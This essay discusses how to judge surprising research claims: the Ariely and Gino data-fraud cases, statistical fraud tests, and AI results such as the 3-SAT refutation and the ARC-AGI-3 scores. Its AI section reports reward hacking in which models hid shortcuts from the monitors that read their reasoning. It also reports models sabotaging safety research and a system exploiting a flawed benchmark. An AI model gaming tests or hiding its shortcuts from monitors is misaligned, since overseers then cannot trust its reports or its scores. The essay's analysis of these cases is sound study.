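In a written response, Wertenbroch said he had never had the data for the published studies and that the evidence of tampering was convincing. He asked the journal to retract the paper, which it did on 2 September. He added that other research, including the replication, still supports the idea that people choose deadlines with penalties to control themselves.

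In *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" in the data but said he couldn't answer the questions from his records or memory. In a later video, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, he said the data couldn't be trusted and that he wasn't sure how this had happened. The bloggers don't say who altered the data. In 2021, they found signs of fabrication in a paper on dishonesty that Ariely co-wrote, and he denied fabricating anything. According to Ethier (2026), in *Data Colada Accuses Duke’s Dan Ariely Of Tampering With Data*, he later said that Duke had cleared him of knowingly falsifying those data.

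The case for tampering in Study 2 rests mostly on the structure of the data. The size of the effect was a good reason for suspicion but little more, since Uri and colleagues accept that effects of 2.5 sometimes occur, mainly when researchers check that participants noticed something obvious. The failed replication wasn't enough to show tampering either, and the journal's editor told Retraction Watch that on its own it was no basis for considering a retraction.

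The difference between the sections in Study 1 had an effect size of about 0.6, which isn't unusual, and the conclusion depends on the history of the file. The match with the 2001 draft is probably the strongest evidence in either post. The bloggers had taken their grading rule from the other section, so they couldn't have chosen it to fit the draft.

### The Gino case

File history is also central to the case of Francesca Gino, a former Harvard Business School professor whom Data Colada accused in 2023 of using fraudulent data in four papers. All four have been retracted, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. Gino denies misconduct and sued Harvard and the bloggers. The judge dismissed her claims against the bloggers before ruling on the rest of the case.

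During the dispute, Gino presented a data file that matched her published results and said Harvard should have used it. Harvard says she fabricated it. Simonsohn (2026) explains in *Metadata Falsificada* that the date stored inside the Excel file showed that someone had last saved it in September 2023, eight days before she announced it. Someone could have innocently opened and saved an old file, but that would also have updated the computer's own record, which dated the last change to 2010. Copying a file can only make the computer's date newer, so an expert hired by Harvard concluded that someone had backdated the file.

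On 2 November 2026, a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims without a trial. He found that no reasonable jury could conclude that Harvard had revoked her tenure dishonestly or without a reasonable basis (Flaherty, 2026, *Judge Sides With Harvard in Gino’s Tenure Case*). He did not decide whether she had committed research misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). Harvard's defamation claim against Gino is still pending.

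Gino has since asked the judge to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract, arguing that he applied the wrong legal standard. According to *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026), she also says that one of Harvard's findings relied on a timeline of computer files that even Harvard's own expert disagreed with.

A week after the ruling, the bloggers made accusations about a fifth paper, on leadership in teams that folded T-shirts. In *Data Falsificada #5*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2026) compared Gino's data file with an earlier one from a research assistant and found different shirt counts for 29 of 159 participants. The assistant had warned that the earlier file might contain mistakes. The bloggers reply that such mistakes would be few and random, and couldn't account for the pattern they found.

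### False alarms and careful forgers

Anyone who searches enough honest datasets will find some that look faked. Suppose 1% of 10,000 datasets are fake, and a test flags half of the fakes and 1% of the honest ones. It will flag 50 fakes and 99 honest datasets, so about two out of three accusations would be wrong. If a second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, both tests will flag about 25 fakes and one honest dataset.

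Real tests are rarely that independent, because a single scrambled column can affect several of them. Investigators also tend to notice an oddity first and then calculate how improbable it is, which makes almost any dataset look suspicious if they search long enough. A better test uses evidence that did not contribute to the suspicion, such as the statistic in the 2001 draft.

Missed forgeries are probably the harder problem. A careful forger could use a computer to generate data with a modest effect, realistic correlations and plenty of round numbers, and the result would pass every statistical test described here. The GRIM test also has almost no power when an average reported to two decimal places comes from 100 or more whole-number answers. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence that data are genuine, and the forgers who get caught are probably careless.

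An older copy of the file can expose even a skilled forger, but only if somebody kept one. Repeating the experiment doesn't require the original file. It should eventually reveal a false claim however well someone faked the data, but it won't reveal faked data if the claim is true. Biologists have confirmed Mendel's ratios many times since 1900, and they still don't know why his own counts matched those ratios so closely.

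## Easy wins and surprising results in AI

Yudkowsky was thinking of his own field, AI alignment, when he asked what we can infer from a missing study. Alignment is the problem of giving AI systems designs and goals that stay safe as they become more capable. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he recalls that before 2015 plenty of people were making AI more capable, but almost nobody worked on alignment. Should he have concluded that there was nothing useful to find, since academics would presumably have been finding it otherwise?

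His model of research suggests that he shouldn't have. Alignment offered few citations and little prestige, so academics could have ignored it even if it was useful. But they would also have ignored it if it had been too hard to work on, so later results are better evidence. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which people compared pairs of short video clips and a program learned the goal from their choices. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make. AI companies later trained chatbots in a similar way. Some useful work was therefore probably possible by 2015, though perhaps not much earlier, because the method relied on then-recent advances in neural networks.

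Laboratories now pay people to fix well-known faults in chatbots, so many people have both the skill and the motive to find an easy fix. If none has been found, that is stronger evidence than it used to be that none exists. Even so, researchers haven't found everything. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Either easy gains remained in a field that rewards finding them, or the agents made the search much easier.

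The study covers only failures that people already know how to measure. Paying for better scores also creates a problem, because researchers and AI systems can raise a score without improving the behaviour.

### When the measure improves but the behaviour doesn't

Developers often train a model by having a program grade its answers. The model can then learn shortcuts that earn a good grade without doing the task, such as writing code that passes the given tests but fails on other inputs. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and shortcuts often appear there, so developers can look for them by reading it.

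Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model for mentioning shortcuts. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer during the run, which would look like a big improvement on its own, but signs of shortcuts in the answers themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned ones by the end.

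The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by mentioning fewer of them. Shortcuts still earned good grades, so training favoured taking them without mentioning them. A passage of the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) supports this explanation. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant. The run was small and not part of any production model, which limits how far the numbers apply to other models.

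In an older example, attackers could often make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for people to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven disrupted the information that attack programs use, which made the usual attacks fail but left the classifier's weaknesses in place. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partially. Later researchers also broke most of the newer defences they examined, including many designed for language models. A near-perfect score against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence works until somebody skilled has tried to break that particular defence.

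A simple safety method called inoculation prompting has a better record. When developers have to train a model on examples that contain a flaw, they add an instruction that asks for the flaw during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. Because the instruction accounts for the flaw, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit.

Two teams published the idea in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. Tan and colleagues trained a model on replies in Spanish and in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the model later used capitals but mostly answered in English. Wichers and colleagues trained models on code that passed only the given test, with an instruction to write such code. These models later wrote code that worked beyond the given test more often than models trained without the instruction.

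The method later worked in a harder test. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had begun to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotaging safety research. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%.

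But those models still cheated on the programming tasks almost every time. Developers also have to know about a flaw before they can ask for it, and Wichers and colleagues found that the method sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions. It's not very surprising that such an easy method hadn't been found earlier. Asking for misbehavior is an odd way to prevent it, and researchers had only recently discovered that training on a narrow fault could cause much broader ones, so few people had been looking for a fix, and only for a short time.

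### Three claims that failed

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that rewrote programs for graphics chips, and reported that some ran 10 to 100 times faster. Engineers had spent years tuning the standard versions of these programs, so gains that large should have raised suspicion. Outside users soon tried the code and found that one program with a reported 150-fold speed-up ran about three times slower than the standard version.

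The test was faulty. Some of the new programs could skip the calculation by reading the right answer from memory that the standard program had just used. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited the test. The search made this hidden failure much more likely to matter, because a system that tries many programs and keeps the fastest will keep those that skip the calculation, even if they are very rare.

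The next claim failed because the problems had already been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

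Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it isn't the same as solving the problems. AI soon began solving such problems too, so it would have been a mistake to conclude that it couldn't. In May 2026, OpenAI resolved a problem of Erdős's about distances between points in a plane. In *Math, AI, and the Navier-Stokes Equations*, the computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026) recalls suggesting at the time that such results might stay rare, and says this "did not age well". OpenAI solved ten more open problems in August. In September it solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

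*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), by MIT doctoral student Aidan Toner-Rodgers, reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. Two prominent MIT economists praised the paper. In May 2025, after a review, MIT said it had no confidence in the origin, reliability or validity of the data and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. Citing student privacy, it has not disclosed exactly what the review found.

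A 44% gain isn't absurd, so its size alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. The data were more surprising, because a student had apparently obtained detailed records on 1,018 scientists at a company that had introduced the tool to different teams in random order. That is almost exactly what an economist would ask for. Outsiders couldn't check any of it because the company was anonymous, and the paper went uncorrected for about six months. Outsiders corrected the claims about Sakana's code and the Erdős problems within days, because anyone with a suitable chip could run the code and Bloom could recognise the old papers.

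### A surprising result that was true

A year after the Erdős mistake, the same suspicion would have led people to reject a correct result about 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed *c* above zero.

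On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a method that refutes the hypothesis. Apart from a less important factor, its running time is

$$2^{O\left(n\,\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

As *n* grows, the quantity multiplying *n* in the exponent shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed *c*.

Gasarch published his reasons for believing the hypothesis in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), about two years after writing them down. The post appeared on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with the computer scientist Lance Fortnow. His first reason was that many people had looked for a faster method and failed, which he called worth noting but not mathematical evidence. He gave the same reason for two other beliefs, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and one about finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. AI systems refuted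 all three beliefs within about a month. Gasarch was right about a fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI had proved.

Repeated failure to find an answer is strong evidence only if the people searching could have found it. Researchers who share the same training and techniques may all miss the same thing, much as repeated tests of one contaminated pot all give the same wrong reading. AI systems search differently, so they may find what those researchers missed.

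The old beliefs were not far off, either. For the three-number problem, the standard method takes about *n*² steps, and the new one takes about *n* to the power 1.9992. With a billion numbers, that would save less than 2% of the steps, even if the new method added no other overhead. Gasarch suggests replacing the old conjecture with a new one, that nobody can get below *n* to the power 1.5, "at least until AI" does it.

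The 3-SAT method has no practical value. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version with the best bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. This is because the multiplier in the formula falls very slowly. Ignoring constants and using logarithms to base 2, it is 1 at 65,536 variables and still 0.5 at 2 to the power 256. So although the result was a major discovery, no company had missed out on a profit by failing to find it earlier.

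### What a machine-checked proof settles

In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he assumes a new proof is wrong until something convinces him otherwise. A week later, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), he wrote that he hadn't verified OpenAI's proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast". By then, OpenAI had released a machine-checked proof, in which the program Lean had verified every step, Anthropic had released its own paper, and Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted simpler proofs.

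Bayes' rule shows why a checked proof can overcome a very low prior. Suppose you gave the refutation a 1% chance of being possible and, if it is possible, a 10% chance that somebody would have a checked proof by now. If it is impossible, a checked proof could exist only because of a bug in Lean or an error in the statement that experts had missed. Suppose the chance of that is one in a million. The likelihood ratio is then 100,000, and the odds move from 99 to 1 against to about 1,000 to 1 in favour. With an ordinary manuscript, the chance of seeing a convincing but wrong proof might also be 10%. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and the odds would stay at 99 to 1 against.

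A reader can also trust a machine-checked proof without knowing how many other attempts failed. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 major open problems in October 2026, after solving under 10% of the problems it had given its AI. The failures matter a lot for judging how capable the system is, but not for judging whether a particular checked theorem is true. The best result from hundreds of noisy experiments, by contrast, would need to be heavily discounted.

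A reader still has to check exactly what the program verified. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean than about people coding a theorem incorrectly, so that Lean verifies the wrong theorem. For example, any claim about all even primes greater than 2 is easy to prove, because there are no such primes. A reader should also check that the proof doesn't add unproved assumptions or use the "sorry" keyword, which lets Lean accept an unfinished step.

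Szeider read the Lean statement for the 3-SAT result. It correctly expresses the intended theorem, and although its bound is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper, it is still enough to refute the hypothesis. The refutation doesn't imply that other hard problems have become easier. Fortnow notes that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2ⁿ steps, and that results that relied on the hypothesis may still be true for other reasons.

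A checked theorem can also come with a faulty written proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked it to put their faulty proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which gives −1 instead of 1 at *x* = 0. The chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have believed the original argument.

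Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. To control the size of one function, the written proof uses four extra derivatives of another, while the Lean version uses five and therefore proves a weaker estimate. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that it still needs the usual review. This matters much more to mathematicians who want to reuse the proof's intermediate steps than to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true.

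### One model, two scores

Most claims about AI capability rest on test scores, which need the same careful reading. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When it launched in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle and leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, according to the test's organiser, ARC Prize. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

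ARC Prize verified the 100% score, even though a jump from under 1% in eight months sounds like the result of a broken test. The model achieved it on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% on the standard one. The higher score shows what the model can do with suitable software around it, which is useful to someone who plans to build such software. The standard score is fairer for comparing models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, so a reader who compared that with the 100% would rank the two models in the wrong order.

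### Are company announcements just advertising?

Some critics advise treating a company's announcement of a new model as an advertisement, since the company needs customers and investors. This advice has some merit. Sakana's speed-ups and the Erdős post were both company claims that made the company's technology look better than it was. Companies can also mislead by choosing which true number to put first. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, in a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences. Nearly all the successes used two bugs, and without those bugs the rate of full success was 4.4%.

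But Anthropic also published the lower figure. Google had no obvious commercial reason to reveal that its training had made a model's shortcuts harder to see, so that admission is more believable than a boast would be. The materials study was the least reliable of the group, even though it wasn't tied to a product for sale. A reader who dismissed everything OpenAI announced in 2026 as marketing would have been wrong about Navier–Stokes and 3-SAT, two of the year's biggest results.

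A commercial motive is a good reason to expect selective reporting, but little reason to think a result is false once outsiders can check it. OpenAI had as much to gain from the 3-SAT announcement as from the Erdős post, but for 3-SAT it released a proof that anyone could run through Lean.
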